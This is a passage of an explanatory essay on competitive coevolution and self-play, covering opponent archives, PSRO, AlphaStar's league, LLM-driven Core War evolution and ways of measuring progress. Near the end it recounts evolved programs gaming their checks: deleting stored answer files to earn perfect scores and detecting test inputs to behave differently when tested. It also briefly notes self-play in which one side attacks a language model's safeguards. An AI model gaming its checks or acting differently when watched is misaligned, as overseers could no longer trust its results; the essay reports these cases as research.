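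Evolving opponents can create rewards. In the example with A, B and C, the ability to beat opponent 4 earns no points until opponent 4 exists. Opponent 4 loses to only one of the three individuals, while each of the other opponents loses to two, so opponent 4 leaves more offspring. Once there are three copies of it, C earns 3 points instead of 1, even though no rule has changed.

The objection could also be extended to rock-paper-scissors, because its designer wrote down every payoff and could calculate the whole cycle in advance. Paper's success still depends on there being rocks to beat, which is more than a crowding effect. But when the designer knows every possible type, the population determines only how many there are of each. It contributes more when mutation produces opponents that nobody has listed, as in Lubberts and Miikkulainen's Go experiment. The designers made rare victories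 count for more, but which victories were rare depended on the networks that had evolved.

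## How do leagues and archives of past opponents steer what is selected?

When a population replaces its members, it also loses the tests they posed. If no rock players remain in a rock-paper-scissors population, for example, scissors players no longer lose. Rosin and Belew's hall of fame prevents this loss of tests by saving a copy of the best individual from every generation and making later individuals play a random sample of these old champions, which do not reproduce. The hall of fame was one of the techniques that sped up the evolution of Lubberts and Miikkulainen's Go networks.

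### A slower target

If the algorithm draws opponents evenly from all past champions, the latest champion accounts for a tenth of the matches after 10 generations and a thousandth after 1,000. The mix of opponents that determines fitness therefore changes more and more slowly.

An idealised game of rock-paper-scissors shows how much facing past champions slows the cycling. Suppose the first champion is rock and each new champion is the best reply to the opponents it faces. If each faces only its predecessor, the champions are rock, paper, scissors, rock and so on. If each faces all past champions equally, and the current type is kept when scores tie, the first rock is followed by 3 papers, 6 scissors, 9 rocks, 12 papers and 15 scissors. The champions still cycle, but after the papers, each phase lasts three generations longer than the one before.

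George Brown proposed the second procedure in 1951 as a way to solve games, and called it fictitious play. After the 46 generations above, the archive holds 10 rocks, 15 papers and 21 scissors, and it approaches an even mixture as the run continues. But no single champion plays that mixture, so each one remains easy to beat.

Slowing the target also has a drawback, which Miconi and Channon call ossification in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*. A growing part of the selection pressure is fixed and reflects the accidents of one run. They cite simulated predator and prey robots that Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved with and without a hall of fame. In the more complex versions of the task, robots evolved with a hall of fame were better at beating their own ancestors, but they lost more often than they won against robots evolved without one.

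Keeping only the last few champions avoids ossification, but successive champions tend to be alike, so they test much the same thing. Miconi and Channon instead use the population itself as the archive. Their algorithm repeatedly pits two random individuals against each other and replaces any individual that has lost N times. Strong individuals remain as opponents for a long time but are eventually replaced.

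### Which past opponents to keep

An archive's value also depends on how varied its opponents are. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, compared four methods on simulated predator and prey robots, running each method ten times. A predator scores higher the sooner it catches the prey, and the prey's score is 1 minus the predator's. The table gives the average scores of each method's best robots against the best opponents from all four methods.

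| Method | Opponents during evolution | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Random past champions from the same run, as in the hall of fame | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Maxsolve* | As above, but the archive has a size limit and drops weaker members | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Archive* | Past champions from ten populations that share one archive | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | Current opponents only, with an extra check before a robot may replace another | 0.57 | 0.72 |

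Sharing an archive between ten populations produced significantly better robots than filling it from one, while dropping weak members from the archive made no significant difference. The Generalist method, which Nolfi had helped to develop earlier, uses no archive and did best. It evolves copies of ten robots against ten strong opponents for 20 generations, then tests them against all 80 opponents in the population. A copy replaces an existing robot only if it does better on this wider test, which filters out improvements that work only against the ten training opponents. In this task, at least, checking each change against many current opponents worked better than keeping an archive of old ones.

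A designer can also keep a single old opponent as a reference. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, Shi, Xie and Li (2025) score each individual partly against a "marker" individual and partly against the current opponents. The marker stays the same across generations until the population meets the criteria for a new one. In rock-paper-scissors, this brought an evolutionary algorithm about 170 times closer to the equilibrium, by their measure, than the same kind of algorithm without a marker. Two standard game-solving methods, one of them fictitious play, came even closer in that game, but fictitious play did far worse in versions with 100 and 1,000 strategies.

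### Solving for the right mixture of opponents

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues proposed in 2017, calculate how much weight each past opponent should get. A policy is an agent's complete way of playing. The method repeats four steps:

1. Play all the policies found so far against each other and record the results in a payoff matrix.
2. Find an equilibrium mixture of these policies.
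3. Train a new policy to score as well as possible against opponents drawn from that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the collection and start again.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the collection holds only rock, the next policy is paper. The equilibrium of rock and paper is all paper, so scissors comes next. With all three, the equilibrium is the even mixture, which no new policy can beat, so the search ends. Fictitious play is still some way from that mixture after 46 generations.

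Larger games have far more than three policies. Shi and colleagues note that playing the matches and training each new policy become computationally demanding as the collection grows.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind used a more elaborate pool of opponents to train AlphaStar for the strategy game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, call this method league training. Each agent was a neural network that first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. It then improved by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's connections to make actions that lead to wins more likely.

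The league trained twelve agents for 44 days. The system periodically froze a copy of an agent and added it to the league as a permanent opponent, accumulating almost 900 such players. The final agents were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

The twelve agents had three different roles, which Vinyals and colleagues define by whom an agent plays, when the league receives a copy of it and whether it starts again:

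- The three main agents were the ones DeepMind wanted to end up with. They played 35% of their matches against current main agents and 50% against all past players. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and old main agents that they could no longer beat. Main agents never started again.
- The three main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents. If one won less than 20% of its games, it could practise on earlier copies of them. Once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league received a copy and the exploiter went back to the network that had learned from human games.
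- The six league exploiters trained against all past players, to find strategies that nobody in the league could beat. The league received a copy when one beat every player in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit. The exploiter then had a 25% chance of starting again.

An exploiter could succeed without playing well in general, by using a surprise attack that any prepared opponent would stop. Restarting from human-like play gave it a chance to find a different attack. Copies of the exploiters remained in the league, so the main agents had to cope with all these attacks.

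Resetting an exploiter works only if it can catch up quickly. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which rebuilt AlphaStar's league with less computing power, found that one exploiter training period would take more than ten days at AlphaStar's number of steps. With shorter periods, the exploiters were too weak to threaten the main agent, which trained continuously, and the gap widened during the run. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using three types of agent considerably increases the computation needed.

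### More matches against harder opponents

Uniform sampling would have wasted most of the main agents' matches on players that they nearly always beat. AlphaStar therefore used prioritised fictitious self-play, in which the chance of meeting an opponent depends on the agent's win rate x against it. The system gives each opponent a weight f(x) and divides it by the sum of all the weights. The usual weighting is

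f(x) = (1 − x)^p

where p is a positive number that the designer chooses. With p = 2, opponents that the agent beats in 90%, 50% and 20% of games have weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. These add up to 0.90, so the opponents receive about 1%, 28% and 71% of the matches.

The system instead used f(x) = x(1 − x) for main exploiters and for struggling main agents. This weighting favours opponents about as strong as the agent, because an agent learns little from losing every game.

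| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Uniform | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The weighting has a strong effect in a large league. Suppose an agent beats 899 players in 95% of games but beats one exploiter in only 10%. Under uniform sampling, that exploiter would account for about one match in 900, and the agent could ignore it with almost no effect on its average win rate. With p = 2, the exploiter accounts for 26% of matches. Its share falls to 10% once the agent wins half of their games, and to 0.1% once the agent wins 95%.

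Competitive fitness sharing and prioritised self-play both emphasise difficult opponents. Competitive fitness sharing measures difficulty by how many other individuals beat an opponent, while prioritised self-play uses only the agent's own record against it. Under prioritised self-play, an agent therefore still plays many matches against an opponent it cannot beat, even if everyone else defeats that opponent easily.

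The weighting of opponents affects which agents count as good. Uniform sampling rewards a high average win rate, while weighting hard opponents heavily comes closer to rewarding a good worst-case result. PSRO differs from both because its equilibrium can give many past policies zero weight. According to *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023), which applied league training to simulated football, the main difference from PSRO is that a league's main agent has to beat everyone in the pool, not just a subset chosen by game-theoretic methods.

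### What the parts of the league contributed

To see which parts mattered, Vinyals and colleagues ran shorter experiments on one map with one of the game's three races. They first trained only main agents and varied how they matched these agents with opponents. The last column gives the agent's win rate against the past version of itself that it did worst against, averaged over time.

| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against own past |
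|---|---|---|
| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, hardest first | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current agents only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current agents, half past players, hardest first | 1,540 | 71% |

In this experiment, agents that trained only against current opponents became nearly as strong as those that trained against a mixture of current and past opponents, but they forgot how to beat some of their earlier versions. Agents that trained only against past opponents forgot less but were much weaker.

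They then added the exploiters. The last column shows relative population performance, which compares whole leagues when each uses its equilibrium mixture of players.

| League | Elo rating of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

The exploiters made the main agents stronger, even though DeepMind never intended to use the exploiters themselves. Match results from the full league suggest why. Vinyals and colleagues counted three-way cycles in which each player won at least 70% of its games against the next. About 3,000,000 of these cycles included an exploiter, while about 200 contained only main agents.

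Part of this gap arises because more of the possible triples include an exploiter. But if a third of the players had been main agents, about one triple in 27 would have consisted only of main agents, far more than one in 15,000. The exploiters moved in cycles, while the main agents, which had to counter all of them, mostly improved along a single scale. This fits the simulations by Czarnecki and colleagues, in which a large enough pool of opponents allowed selection to get past the cycles that trapped small populations.

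Human data mattered even more than the exploiters. Main agents trained without it reached an Elo rating of only 149, compared with 1,540 for those that used it in every way DeepMind had devised. Training started from human games, penalized agents for straying too far from human play, and rewarded them for following openings that people had used. Human play therefore strongly shaped the strategies that emerged, as did the league.

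### Learning and selection

The win rate of each AlphaStar agent depended on a changing population of opponents, but the league did not select agents the way an evolutionary algorithm does. Each agent was a single network that changed by gradient learning, which makes small adjustments to a network's connections in the direction expected to produce more wins. The system added copies of main agents to the league on a schedule, so a main agent that played badly left as many copies as one that played well. These copies served only as opponents, and no new agent started from one. Resets were not a form of selection either, because an exploiter always returned to the same network trained on human games rather than to a copy of a more successful agent.

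Population-based training adds selection among agents to their individual learning. Max Jaderberg and colleagues used it in 2019 to train agents for Capture the Flag, a team game within the video game Quake III Arena. The agents learned by reinforcement learning as they played one another, while the algorithm replaced weak agents with copies of stronger ones. Each copy inherited what the stronger agent had learned as well as its settings, which the algorithm then altered slightly.

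These settings included internal rewards, which are points an agent receives for events during a match and not only for winning it. The designers chose winning as the criterion, but which internal rewards led to wins depended on the population. Agents with more effective rewards left more copies, which is selection in the strict sense.

Gradient learners can cycle through strategies as they adapt to each other, just as evolving populations can, which is why both kinds of system use archives of past opponents. The distinction between gradient learning and evolution matters more for what changes during training. AlphaStar altered individual agents, while population-based training also altered which agents were in the population.

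### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) combines an archive with selection in the strict sense and uses a language model to produce variation. Its programs compete in Core War, a 1984 game in which short programs called warriors share a memory of 8,000 cells. The warriors take turns executing instructions, and the goal is to make the others crash. Some scatter harmful instructions through the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and others search for an enemy before attacking.

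A run starts with one warrior. In the first round the algorithm evolves a second warrior to beat it, in the next round a third to beat both, and so on. Earlier champions never change. In a battle between N warriors that lasts T steps,

fitness of i = Σ (N/T) × Aᵢ(τ) ÷ Σⱼ Aⱼ(τ), summed over the steps τ = 1 to T

where Aᵢ(τ) is 1 if warrior i is still running at step τ and 0 if it is not. At every step, the surviving warriors divide N/T points equally. Suppose that four warriors all survive the first half of a battle, and two then crash. Each earns 0.5 points in the first half, and each survivor earns another 1 point in the second. The final scores are 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. A warrior therefore gains by surviving and by outlasting the others. The average is always 1 as long as somebody survives, much as it was always 0.5 in rock-paper-scissors.

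Within a round, the algorithm sorts warriors into cells by how much memory they use and how many parallel processes they start. It repeatedly picks a warrior and asks the language model GPT-4.1 mini for an improved version, which takes over its cell if it scores higher than the warrior already there. The model receives the old warrior's code but not its battle results, so any adaptation to particular opponents has to come from selection. Because warriors compete for places only within their own cell, unusual types survive, as they do under fitness sharing. When Kumar and colleagues put all the warriors in one cell, performance fell, especially in later rounds.

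The opponents stay the same throughout a round, so each round is an ordinary search with a fixed fitness function. The fitness function changes only between rounds, when a new champion joins the opponents.

### Specialists and generalists

As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the resulting programs beat or tied 96.3% of the human warriors, but each program had evolved against just one opponent and on average beat or tied only 27.9%. Programs that the model wrote without any evolution beat 1.7% on average.

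They then ran many rounds from each of 96 human warriors and tested the champions one on one against 317 human warriors. On average, the share that a champion beat or tied rose from round to round. One of the best beat or tied 84.5%. The test warriors played no part in selection, so facing a series of evolved opponents made the programs more general.

Kumar and colleagues also found that facing more past champions reduced cycling. When each new warrior faced up to ten champions instead of only the latest, there were 77% fewer cycles of three champions.

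Champions from different runs also behaved more alike in later rounds. Kumar and colleagues measured this by comparing the champions' scores against each of the human warriors. The trend was weak and appeared only in statistics over many runs. They also compared the champions' code, using a model that turns text into lists of numbers, and found that it stayed as varied as before. The numbers did reflect some of what the code did, since a simple formula based on them predicted about 44% of the variation in how general a warrior was. The runs therefore seem to have found different programs that did similar things.

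Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, in which separate species evolve similar traits such as eyes. Part of the similarity has less interesting explanations. All the runs used the same language model, instructions and cells. Two warriors that beat every opponent would also have the same profile by definition, but even the strong example above failed against about one opponent in six, which left room for differences.

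Within each run, behaviour also changed less from one round to the next. Kumar and colleagues point out that this is partly a result of the design, because each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opposition. Fictitious play slows down in the same way in rock-paper-scissors, so a run that settles down has not necessarily produced an unbeatable champion.

### Self-play among language models

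Digital Red Queen changes the programs that a language model writes but not the model itself. Kumar and colleagues credit Aaron Dharna, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune with the first system of this kind, *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), in which language models write strategies for two-player contests. In one such contest a pursuer chases an evader, and in another one side tries to break through a language model's safeguards. Yoram Bachrach and colleagues (2025) similarly used a language model within PSRO to write programs that play draughts.

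Other projects use self-play to train the model itself. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains language models by reinforcement learning on zero-sum games against themselves, to improve their general reasoning. *Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) applies self-play to models that work on software. This is learning in AlphaStar's sense, because it adjusts one model's weights and does not choose among competing copies. In *Foundation Model Self-Play* and Digital Red Queen, by contrast, the opponents shape a collection of programs, and the model that writes them would be no better at Core War in a new run.

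### What the designer of a league controls

The designer of a league does not choose the opponents one by one but writes the rules that decide which of them matter. AlphaStar and Digital Red Queen made these choices differently:

| | AlphaStar | Digital Red Queen |
|---|---|---|
| Matchmaking | Fixed shares for each kind of match, with harder opponents more often | Every candidate faces all the remembered champions in one battle |
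| Starting again | Exploiters return to a network trained on human games | Each round starts from all earlier champions |
| Archive | Frozen copies, added after a 70% win rate or at set times | One champion per round, with a limit on how many count |
| Produced by the run | The strategies, and which past players are hard to beat | The champions, and which programs survive against them |

These rules push selection in a predictable direction. Weighting hard opponents favours agents without serious weaknesses, and resetting exploiters favours narrow attacks. But the designer cannot predict which weaknesses the exploiters will find, and these determine what the main agents have to learn next. If an exploiter happens to discover an early air attack, for example, the main agents play many more matches against air attacks, even though the matchmaking formula is unchanged.

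An archive also preserves the designer's early choices. In the tenth round of Digital Red Queen with a history length of ten, the human-written warrior that started the run still counts as much as the champion of the ninth round.

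## Does beating current opponents mean getting better at the task?

A draughts program that beats all its current opponents may have become a better player, or its opponents may share a weakness that it exploits. Its score is the same either way. In 2009, Thomas Miconi therefore distinguished three kinds of progress, which Nolfi and Pagliuca use in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*:

- Local progress is improvement against current opponents.
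- Historical progress is improvement against opponents from earlier generations of the same run.
- Global progress is improvement against all possible opponents, including those that the run never produced.

Plain competitive coevolution selects only for local progress. Adding an archive of past champions selects for historical progress too. No algorithm can select for global progress directly, because candidates can't be tested against every possible opponent, so researchers estimate it from samples of opponents.

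### Replaying a run

In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed saving the best individual of every generation and, after the run, playing it against the best opponents of all earlier generations. The results form a triangular plot of current individuals against ancestral opponents, or CIAO plot. Nolfi and Floreano's *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998) used the master tournament, which adds matches against later opponents and so fills a square. If predators and prey both improved steadily, predators would beat all earlier prey and lose to all later prey, and the diagonal would divide the square into two solid blocks. Only the matches on the diagonal, which are between contemporaries, resemble those the algorithm itself scored.

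In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon used a master tournament to find out how a run lost a good champion. Their creatures were jointed blocks controlled by neural networks, and they competed in pairs to end up closer to a cube. Each creature's score came from a single contest with the other population's current champion. Miconi and Channon replayed only every tenth generation of 500, which cut the number of matches by a factor of 100.

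In one run, a champion from about generation 110 could beat every sampled opponent, including those that evolved hundreds of generations later. By about generation 120, its population had replaced it with a creature that got even closer to the cube against the current opponent. The opposing population then evolved a counter to this specialist and took the lead, although the old champion would have beaten the opposing population's new champions too.

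A perfect record within one run doesn't show that a creature will do well against opponents from another. Miconi and Channon also played the champions against those of a second run, for a total of 150 opponents each. Two later champions from the first run beat nearly all 150. The champion from generation 110 did much worse, although all three had beaten every opponent from their own run. Miconi and Channon compare judging creatures only against opponents from their own run to confusing a training set with a test set in machine learning.

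All these methods keep only the best individual of each generation, and "best" can be defined in several ways. Bader-Natal and Pollack, in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution* (2004), argue that such records show little about the rest of the population and can miss failures. They instead play whole populations from different generations against each other. For 100 generations with 100 individuals on each side, this takes 100 million matches, compared with 30,000 for the usual method. To reduce the number of matches, they keep a sample of generations and compare the newest population with the oldest in the sample.

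### How selection forgets

The value of a skill that works only against certain opponents depends on how common those opponents are. Suppose dodging raises a prey's chance of escape by 40 percentage points against predators that ambush and does nothing against others. If half the predators ambush, dodging adds 20 points to the prey's average. If 5% do, it adds 2 points, and if none do, it adds nothing. When none do, mutations that damage the skill don't reduce fitness, and if dodging also slows the prey down, selection removes it.

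A population can lose a skill quickly once selection for it stops. In Nolfi and Floreano's experiments, a predator's genome had 256 bits, and each bit had a 2% chance of mutating in every offspring. If a skill depended on 20 particular bits, about 67% of offspring would inherit them all unchanged. After ten generations without selection for the skill, about 2% of lines of descent would have kept all 20 unchanged.

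Forgetting leads to cycling when it makes an old strategy effective again. Once the prey can no longer dodge, predators that ambush do well and multiply. Dodging then becomes valuable again, and the prey have to rediscover it. Each step improves performance against current opponents, but both populations can end up where they started.

### A number game in which every winner is worse

In real games, people can disagree about whether a strategy has improved. Watson and Pollack's *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (2001) avoids this by extending the number game to individuals with several numbers, all of which should be as high as possible. In the intransitive version, only the number on which two individuals are closest counts, and the individual with the higher value for that number wins.

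If players have two numbers each and are compared only on the one where they differ less, (11, 8) beats (10, 10). The first numbers differ by 1 and the second by 2, so only the first count, and 11 is higher than 10. But if objective fitness is the sum of the two numbers, the winner has 19 and the loser 20. The hypothetical run below continues in the same way, with each champion being a mutant that beats the previous champion and takes over the population.

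| Champion | Objective fitness | Against the previous champion | Two champions back | Three back | Four back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 20 | | | | |
| (11, 8) | 19 | Win | | | |
| (9, 9) | 18 | Win | Loss | | |
| (10, 7) | 17 | Win | Loss | Draw | |
| (8, 8) | 16 | Win | Loss | Draw | Loss |

Subjective fitness looks good throughout because every new champion wins all its matches when it first appears. But objective fitness falls at every step, and the last champion is lower on both numbers than the first. The last four columns are a small CIAO plot. The first of these columns, read alone, would suggest unbroken progress, but the next contains only losses.

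Noble reports in the lecture *Co-evolutionary Design II* that this kind of rule lowered objective fitness in Watson and Pollack's experiment, and that random drift was not the cause. Another version, which compared individuals on the number where they differed most, produced specialists with a few high numbers and no generalists.

My table's run of bad steps is not inevitable, however.

 

Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, analyse a simpler algorithm that keeps one individual and replaces it whenever a random mutant beats it. They prove that this individual moves steadily in the direction of the average winning mutation. In the two-number game, half of all winning mutations lower the sum, but the other half raise it by about 2.4 times as much on average. The sum therefore rises about 41% as fast as it would if the higher sum always won.

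This means that intransitivity alone need not stop progress. It doesn't contradict Watson and Pollack's result, because they used populations and numbers with an upper limit. Funes and Pujals also describe games in which intransitivity does stop progress. If the winning mutations balance exactly, the individual wanders at random, and larger populations do not help. In a "deceiving" game, the average winning mutation points towards positions that lose to the starting point, so later generations become almost certain to lose to early ones.

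### Predators and prey that went in circles

Nolfi and Floreano looked for lasting progress in simulated robots, and repeated their basic experiment with real ones, with similar results. The predator had a camera. The prey could move twice as fast but sensed only objects within a few centimetres. A predator scored 1 for touching the prey within the time limit and 0 otherwise, and the prey scored the reverse. Each population of 100 robots evolved for 100 generations, and each robot faced the best opponents of the ten previous generations.

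Averaged over ten runs, performance in the master tournament did not rise at all. The robots kept returning to the same strategies:

1. Predators chased the prey, which worked well against prey that stayed near a wall.
2. Prey switched to moving fast, and the slower predators could not catch them.
3. Predators stayed in one area and attacked when a fast prey came close.
4. Prey went back to keeping still, so waiting predators caught nothing and chasing paid again.

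In the best run, the prey evolved fast movement in generation 21, lost it 15 generations later, and evolved it again in generations 58 and 98. Some prey circled slowly until they sensed a predator and then fled, a combination that could in principle beat both kinds of predator. But they had no sensors at the rear left and right, so they often detected a predator too late.

Nolfi and Floreano then gave the prey a wide-angle camera. Both populations improved in the master tournament, even without an archive. Better sensors allowed the prey to refine a strategy instead of abandoning it. In another experiment, every robot had to cope with five arenas, some with obstacles. Avoiding obstacles is useful whatever the opponent does, so Nolfi and Floreano expected selection to preserve more of what the robots had learned. Average performance rose only slightly, during the first 20 generations, though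 some runs improved for longer.

Evolving robots with a hall of fame improved their master tournament results in both versions of the task. But when the prey had cameras, these robots tended to lose to robots evolved without a hall of fame, so more historical progress did not mean more global progress.

Nolfi and Floreano also took the best robots from their runs and evolved a new population against each one separately. In most versions of the task, the new population soon learned to beat its robot. They concluded that some tasks may have no strategy that works against every opponent. In those tasks, cycling would be the best available outcome, because each population at least adopts a good reply to its current opponents.

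A specialist that beats one champion shows that the champion has a weakness, but the champion could still be better than its ancestors against most opponents. One experiment also showed a clear benefit of coevolution. In an arena with obstacles, where robots located each other by lamps, 8 of 10 new populations failed to produce a predator that caught the best coevolved prey even 15% of the time. The best coevolved predators caught the best prey at least 25% of the time in 9 of 10 runs. Predators in the new populations almost never succeeded at first, so selection had almost no differences in success to act on, while coevolved predators had started against easy prey.

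### Four algorithms over longer runs

Nolfi returned to the question with Pagliuca in 2025, using different robots and far longer runs. Each run lasted 75 billion evaluation steps, enough for at least 75 million contests. Every robot's score was its average over ten contests. The archive methods drew the opponents at random, while the Generalist method picked those that did best against the robots it was about to evolve.

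The Generalist method includes a later check against the whole opposing population, which filters out variations that help against current competitors but hurt against others. Simione and Nolfi (2021) call these "opportunistic variations" in *Long-term progress and behavior complexification in competitive coevolution*.

In the 2025 comparison, all four methods made progress overall, but only the Generalist method improved consistently in every phase. The other three sometimes got worse, though less often than they improved. The abstract's claim that only the Generalist method can produce global progress during evolution is broader than these results support.

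Nolfi and Pagliuca compare the final robots with opponents from ten earlier points in the run, though they do not give numerical rates of progress and regress. If progress is steady, the final robots should do better the further back their opponents come from.

| Method | How many phases back this held |
|---|---|
| Archive | 4 |
| Maxsolve* | 4 |
| Archive* | 3 for predators, 5 for prey |
| Generalist | 10 |

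These are averages over ten runs, so some Generalist runs may have had setbacks. The opponents also came from the robots' own runs. Later opponents are new to an earlier robot, so they test global progress to some extent, but they descend from opponents it did meet. Contests between champions of separate runs are better evidence, and the Generalist robots won these by a clear margin. Two Generalist predators and two Generalist prey scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 opposing champions from the other methods.

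Even these robots had odd weaknesses. One Generalist predator was effective against most prey but spun harmlessly on the spot when a particular prey moved back and forth.

### Measuring how well selection serves the designer

Edwin de Jong proposed the objective fitness correlation in 2007 to measure how well scores track objective fitness when the latter is known. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the subjective and objective fitness of the individuals in a generation. A value of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, 0 means they have no linear relation, and a negative value means individuals with higher scores tend to be worse at the task.

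Under proportional selection, the correlation has a direct meaning. Before mutation, the average objective fitness of the population changes by

r × σₛ × σₒ ÷ s̄

where r is the correlation, σₛ and σₒ are the standard deviations of subjective and objective fitness, and s̄ is the mean subjective fitness. If r is negative, selection makes the population worse at the task.

For example, suppose half a population in the intransitive number game is (10, 10) and half is (11, 8), and a match between copies counts as half a win. Their subjective scores are 0.25 and 0.75, and their objective scores are 20 and 19, so r is −1. The formula gives −1 × 0.25 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = −0.25, so one generation of selection lowers the average objective score from 19.5 to 19.25.

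Yo and de Jong (2007), in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, measured the correlation on the Majority Function, the same cellular automaton task that Pagie and Mitchell used. They shrank the ring from 149 cells to 9, which leaves only 512 possible starting strings, so they could test every rule on all of them. In each generation, 100 rules met 64 evolving strings, and Yo and de Jong compared four ways of scoring both sides:

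- Average score counts successes equally.
- Weighted score gives more credit for rare successes, much like competitive fitness sharing.
- Average informativeness combines the average score with a bonus for telling opponents apart.
- Weighted informativeness does the same but gives a larger bonus for distinctions that few others make.

A string distinguishes two rules if one classifies it correctly and the other does not. A string that all 100 rules get wrong therefore distinguishes no pairs of rules, one that 99 get wrong distinguishes 99 pairs, and one that half get wrong distinguishes 2,500. Like reduced virulence, the bonus favours tests that some rules pass, but the average score still makes up 70% of fitness.

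The correlation started high with all four methods, because a random set of strings represents the full 512 fairly well. It then fell as the strings evolved towards whatever the current rules got wrong. In single runs, it was sometimes negative, so in those generations higher scores went with worse rules. Weighted informativeness kept the correlation highest and produced the best rules. Yo and de Jong report extremely small p-values for these differences, but they treated successive generations as independent observations. Those generations resemble each other, so the p-values overstate the evidence from ten runs per method.

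Results depend on more than a high correlation. Yo and de Jong also evolved rules by testing them against all 512 strings, which makes the correlation exactly 1. With the same total number of tests, all four coevolutionary methods found better rules, because they could run eight generations with the tests that full testing used in one. In a second task, where programs evolved to detect whether a string contained an odd number of 1s, full testing did better than coevolution, and the correlation showed no clear pattern.

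The correlation is also hardest to calculate where it would be most useful. Researchers can do so for 512 strings, but not for StarCraft, where nobody can list all the possible opponents.

### Is the algorithm to blame?

In 1998, Nolfi and Floreano called cycling an intrinsic problem of coevolution that nobody could eliminate completely. By 2025, Nolfi and Pagliuca had concluded that suitable methods can keep a run from settling into cycles. If they are right, particular algorithms may cause the cycling, rather than relative scoring itself.

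Hevia Fajardo and Lehre (2023), in *How Fitness Aggregation Methods Affect the Performance of Competitive CoEAs*, provide unusually well-controlled evidence for this view because they changed only how the algorithm combines the results of an individual's matches. In a simple form of their game, one side chooses a whole number x to make x × y as large as possible, while the other chooses a whole number y to make it as small as possible. The solution is for both to choose 0, since neither can then gain by changing alone.

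Each side has one parent, which produces several mutants, and the highest-scoring mutant becomes the next parent. Suppose the mutants on one side are −2, 0 and 3, and those on the other are −1, 0 and 2.

| x | Results against −1, 0 and 2 | Average result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2, 0, −4 | −0.67 | −4 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −3, 0, 6 | 1 | −3 |

Scoring by the average selects 3 because the opponents happen to lean towards positive numbers, while scoring by the worst result selects 0, the solution. Hevia Fajardo and Lehre prove that when scored by the average, the two sides circle the solution and on average move further away with each cycle, so finding it almost certainly takes a time that grows exponentially with the starting distance. When scored by the worst result, they still cycle but reach the solution in polynomial time. The second proof covers a version that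 produces mutants in a fixed way, and experiments on other versions of the game gave similar results.

Both methods use relative scores, so relative scoring does not by itself prevent an algorithm from finding the solution. The Generalist method supports this, since it also scores robots only against other evolving robots. Forgetting in particular seems to depend on the algorithm, because with a wider set of opponents, losing a skill can again lower a robot's score.

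How well this defence works depends on the game, however. Hevia Fajardo and Lehre's game has a single best choice for each side. In rock-paper-scissors, all three types have the same worst result once all three are present, so scoring by the worst result cannot choose between them. Scoring by the average leads back to cycling. No type beats the other two, so no scoring method can find one that does. The designer can still get a good player from such a run by keeping all three types and mixing them, as PSRO does.

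## What have competing populations evolved that the scoring rule did not ask for?

A coevolving population can fail to improve at its designer's task and still produce behaviour that the designer never imagined. Evolution also produces surprising behaviour without opponents, so the surprise alone does not show that competition was the cause.

### Surprises under a fixed score

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers, many about fixed fitness functions. In one, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures made of blocks to walk, so he scored each by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and stiff and scored well by falling over.

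In another anecdote, researchers gave a broken sorting program to GenProg, which uses evolution to repair faulty programs, and checked whether the output was in order. GenProg evolved a version that always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted. In a separate experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. The candidates never competed in a contest, but one changed all their scores by deleting the files, after which the scoring code gave every candidate perfect marks.

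Even behaviour that looks like an adaptation for outwitting predators can evolve without them. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Programs evolved that recognised the test inputs and stopped copying themselves during the test. After Ofria made the test inputs look like the normal ones, the programs evolved to randomise whether they performed the tasks that sped up copying, so some passed the test and copied themselves faster afterwards.

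### How to tell whether opponents selected a trait

A surprising trait is therefore not evidence of endogenous selection by itself. Better evidence would be a trait that meets three conditions:

- It pays only against the opponents that evolved, or against others like them.
- It disappears, or never spreads, when researchers freeze or replace those opponents.
- The scoring rule does not reward it regardless of the opponent.

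Suppose prey evolve to dodge because predators have started to ambush them. If researchers then freeze the predators, the prey should keep dodging because dodging still helps them. But dodging should never spread if researchers freeze the predators before any of them ambush. The most convincing experiment would test both timings.

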